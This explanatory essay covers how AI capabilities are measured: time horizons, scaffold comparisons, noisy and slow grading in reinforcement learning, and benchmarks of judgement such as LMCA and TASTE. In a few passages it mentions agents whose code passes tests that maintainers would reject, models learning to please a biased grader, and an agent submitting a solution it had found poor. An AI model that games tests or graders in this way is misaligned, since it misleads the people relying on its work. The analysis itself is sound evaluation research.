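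The estimate of 19 minutes for Astra depends heavily on the assumption that it would fail ten imaginary tests. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 real tests, which left too few failures to fit a good curve, and the first fit gave two and a half hours. The researchers then added the imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, which lowered the estimate. How long people would need for the tasks is also uncertain. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), an earlier measurement limited to mathematics, used Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of these times.

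The raw scores are more reliable, and they show large but uneven gains:

| Test, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Agents that reason in text and use tools had already reached horizons of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. The gap between minutes and hours roughly shows how much written reasoning, tools and repeated tries add together, but the two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact ratio. Comparisons that change only the reasoning isolate its effect better. In one, extended thinking more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on OTIS Mock AIME.

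Part of that benefit may come from the length of the text rather than its content. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each mathematics question, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers carried no information about the problem, but a model does more computation when it has more tokens to process. But counting can't replace a chain of thought, because it doesn't record intermediate results for later steps to use.

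### The same model in different scaffolds

In 2024 a good scaffold could make a large difference. SWE-agent, from Princeton University, gave GPT-4 Turbo commands designed for a language model, such as one that shows a file a hundred lines at a time and another that rejects edits that break the code's syntax. With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of 300 real software problems, compared with 11% with an ordinary command line.

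By February 2026 the choice mattered much less, at least among scaffolds that already worked well. METR (2026) compared the general scaffolds it uses for time horizons with the companies' own coding products. The scaffolds differ in how they choose each action:

- ReAct takes an action, looks at the result and repeats.
- Triframe first asks an adviser for a strategy, then has several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them. It carries out only the best-rated one.
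- Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with longer instructions and a better tool for editing files.
- Claude Code is also a loop, but it can start helper agents to search the code or plan.

METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To allow for chance, it recalculated the time horizons many times from random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what would be expected if the two setups were equally good. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%, so Codex may have been slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

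Some of the failures followed from the design of the products. Both products include an instruction to keep a to-do list. In one run, Opus 4.5 found at the last of four planned steps that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway instead of going back. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering further help, although no user was present to reply. People normally use these products interactively and would have stepped in.

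When METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's estimated horizon hardly changed. METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 made for Codex, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A smaller improvement could still be useful, and horizon estimates are too uncertain to detect a small one. Many users disagree with METR. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* describes a general consensus that OpenAI's models work better in Codex than elsewhere.

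The scaffolds in the comparison were also already good. METR normally tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks before it measures a model, and it found that Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. A badly chosen setup can still hurt performance a lot, as ARC-AGI-3's standard setup did when it deleted GPT-6 Astra's earlier reasoning. But every scaffold in METR's test provided the essentials: files, a command line and the results of earlier actions.

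### A step or a gradual spread?

Each new kind of tool became available suddenly, but models took several years to become good at using them. ChatGPT could browse the web in 2023, yet browsing barely raised GPT-4o's score on BrowseComp. Most of the improvement came later, with models that had learned to plan a search and judge what they found. On a single task, this gradual progress can look like a sudden jump, because a tool is of little use until the model can choose it, write a correct request and interpret the result.

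A model that does each of those three things correctly 50% of the time uses the tool successfully 12.5% of the time. If it does each correctly 90% of the time, its success rate rises to 73%.

More frequent tool calls don't reliably show that a model is better at using tools. Lin and Xu rewarded their model for using code earlier. It then made its first call about 1,000 tokens into an answer instead of about 4,000, and its average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but its accuracy on competition problems stayed the same.

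Nobody has published scores for the same tasks, with and without tools, for every model generation since 2022. WeirdML V2 allows no outside tools, but its early record is too short to fill the gap.

The use of AI tools spread gradually among programmers. In a second study, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) had 57 open-source developers list their tasks in advance and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Over that year, more and more developers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and METR found it increasingly hard to recruit and keep participants for a study that sometimes required them to work without AI.

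## Tasks where success cannot be checked quickly

A coding agent can run its program and learn within seconds whether it works. Someone who chooses a research project may wait months to learn whether it was a good choice, and even then experts may disagree. Language models trail human experts at work like this. It is harder to establish whether they are also improving more slowly, because an ability is hard to measure, as well as to train, when success can't be checked quickly.

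### Feedback in training and at work

Reinforcement learning depends on accurate scores. Suppose half of a model's attempts are good and a grader passes or fails each one, misjudging a share e at random. Good attempts pass with probability 1 − e and bad ones with probability e, so the gap between their average scores is 1 − 2e. The random variation in the scores stays the same, and averaging over n attempts shrinks it by a factor of √n. To get an equally clear signal, training therefore needs

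1 ÷ (1 − 2e)²

times as many attempts as it would with a perfect grader.

| Share of attempts the grader misjudges | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 times as many |
| 25% | 4 times as many |
| 40% | 25 times as many |

A grader that is right only 50% of the time does no better than chance, so the model learns nothing from it. Extra attempts don't help if the grader's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, if a grader favours long reports, the model learns to write long reports.

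Slow scores damage training as much as wrong ones. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, and the model's attempts at each step had to be scored before the next step could begin. Scoring that took a minute per step would add about a week of waiting, and scoring that took a day per step would add about 28 years.

An agent at work also needs feedback, because it can't abandon a failing approach until it learns that the approach is failing. Suppose an agent has 24 hours, and each independent approach has a 30% chance of success. If the result of each approach is clear after two hours, the agent can try 12 and has a 99% chance that at least one works. If each result takes 12 hours, the agent can try two, and the chance is 51%. With no feedback before the deadline, the agent can try only one, and the chance is 30%.

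Progress should therefore be slower where feedback is slow or vague. Training on mathematics and code could weaken this effect, since planning and spotting contradictions are useful in almost any task. Alternatively, models may start from a lower level on tasks with slow or vague feedback but improve at the same rate. A tenfold gap in time horizons would then be a constant delay of about 12 months, based on METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

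### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark in which agents change code to solve real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests decide whether each change works. In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes written by recent agents. The tests check what the code does, but maintainers also have to read it, maintain it and fit it into the rest of the project.

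METR concludes that people who take benchmark scores at face value can overestimate how useful agents are, but only if the agents work without better prompting or human feedback. Programmers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it, so some of the rejected changes may have needed only another round of revision. The finding also covers only one period. If maintainers keep rejecting half of the changes, the benchmark overstates what agents can do but not how fast they are improving relative to their starting point. If training teaches agents to pass tests without writing better code, the rejected share will grow.

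In his January note for METR, Kwa explains that this kind of gap is hard to avoid because companies can train models on any task that software can score. Models therefore tend to do better on such tasks than in real work. To avoid this problem, a benchmark would need more realistic tasks than the companies can build for their own training.

METR's own suite has the same weakness. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when the scoring covers the quality of the whole result and not only what an algorithm can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original time-horizon data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of tasks that took people at least a minute. It argues that this result was more realistic and should have been the headline. Those models are now well over a year old, so the figure describes the gap in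 early 2025, not the performance of current agents.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

In their update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, according to Newsroom America's summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. The strength of this result depends on the number of designs. At 95% confidence, the true share of useful designs could be as high as 26% if there were ten designs, but would be below 3% if there were 100.

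Even so, models show signs of improvement. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Its staff found none of the designs useful, so a design can presumably meet that bar without being useful.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset (LMCA), one of five tasks that METR (2026) used to test Opus 5.5 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes the dataset, in which each item pairs a text defending a position with a critique of it, on topics such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. Experts rate how central the attacked point is, how much the critique weakens it, and how correct and clear the critique is. They also rate how much of the critique is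 irrelevant ("dead weight"), whether it keeps to one issue, and its overall quality. The original dataset had 951 rated critiques. According to Epoch AI, it has grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, with 2,140 expert ratings. Experts in these fields often disagree about the right conclusion, but they can still judge the quality of an argument.

A model rates the same critiques, and its error is the distance between its ratings and the expert's. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used an earlier version with 763 critiques, gives the formula for critiques that the expert found reasonably clear:

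error = 0.5|Δoverall| + 0.2|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1|Δclarity| + 0.1|Δcorrectness| + 0.05|Δdead weight| + 0.05|Δsingle issue|.

Each Δ is the difference between the expert's rating and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an expert rates a critique 0.9 for centrality because it attacks the main point of a text, 0.2 for strength because it hardly damages that point, and 0.3 overall. If a model rates the critique 0.7 for strength and 0.7 overall, and agrees with the expert about the rest, its error is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.29.

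A model can do well on checkable tasks and still show poor judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

In the MIT Technology Review coverage, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

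### Choosing between research proposals

Judging ideas is a central part of research, and a project's results can take months to arrive. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept only the judgements they reported strong confidence in, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with 77% of these choices. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with 60%.

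Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95 times in 100. Fable 5's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, but clearly below the human estimate.

With 92 pairs, the test can reliably distinguish two models only if their scores differ by about 20 points or more, assuming their errors are unrelated. The gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is smaller than that.

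TASTE also measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong about which projects will succeed. A model with better judgement would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. Finding out who was right would mean carrying out the proposals.

Baig and colleagues built the test because automating safety research would require models that can evaluate ideas as well as produce them. A model with good judgement could also grade other models' ideas in training. By the formula above, a grader that is right 60% of the time needs 25 times as many attempts as a perfect one, and one that is right 77% of the time needs about 3.4 times as many. Human researchers would thus give a much clearer signal, but they are far slower readers and cost far more.

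### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

METR found that time horizons also grew exponentially outside its software tasks, at similar rates but from different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. However, the other domains also consist largely of automatically scored benchmarks, such as tests of operating a computer by sight. The results show that rapid progress isn't limited to one set of software tasks, but they are weak evidence about progress without quick feedback.

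OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers less tidy work, the tasks that its own employees gave to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's type of curve to these figures gives a 50% time horizon that rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. Agents succeeded much more often on long tasks, but the curve became flatter, so the 80% horizon, which estimates the task length at which they are dependable, rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. This may help explain why Naam, who compared 80% horizons, found that OpenAI's internal results were falling further behind the benchmarks. However,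 two bands are too few to determine the curve's shape, and the 80% figures are far outside both.

Success also varied greatly between types of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Feedback alone can't explain this gap, because engineers can test whether serving code works and how fast it runs, but writing it can still be too hard for agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

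LMCA provides more direct but mixed evidence about transfer. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* found that models' scores matched their general capabilities well, so models that are better at checkable tasks tend to be better at judging arguments too. But letting a model reason at length typically didn't improve its ratings. Long reasoning helps a great deal in competition mathematics, probably because a model can check its calculations as it goes, whereas a model that misjudges an argument may just write a longer defence of its first impression.

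That result doesn't show that training on checkable tasks is useless for judgement. A reasoning model keeps what it learned in training even when it answers without a chain of thought, so comparing its answers with and without one measures the value of thinking longer, not of the training. A better experiment would give two copies of a base model the same further training, except that only one would practise on mathematics and code, and then compare how they rate arguments. Better pretraining could also raise scores on both checkable tasks and judgement tasks without any transfer between them.

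### Is the gap closing?

Models have improved at some work that is hard to check, but there are too few data to show whether the gap between their performance on this work and on checkable tasks is narrowing. Ratings of evaluation design improved within a year, and agents at OpenAI roughly doubled their success rate on the shorter employee tasks in seven months. In Naam's comparison, the gap appears to be widening, while TASTE has only enough pairs to detect a large change. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", which does not establish how much the newer model's judgement improved.

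Slow checking makes trends on these tasks hard to measure, just as it makes training hard. METR's time-horizon suite runs 228 tasks six times each, producing almost 1,400 results per model, and software scores nearly all of them. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% on a test like TASTE would take roughly 1,500 pairs per model if the two models' errors were unrelated. TASTE can reuse its labels for every new model, but evaluation design needs new human scores each time. Other open-ended work may too, such as Sunlight, a task METR (2026) uses to test whether an agent can carry out open-ended research and write a report. If the scorers also become stricter as models improve, scores could stay flat despite real progress.

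Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Models could still improve quickly on these tasks while lagging behind their benchmark results. If horizons on hard-to-check work were 30 times shorter but doubled just as often, they would reach today's benchmark level in about 18 months at the latest rate. If they doubled half as often, they would take three years, and benchmark horizons would be much further ahead by then.
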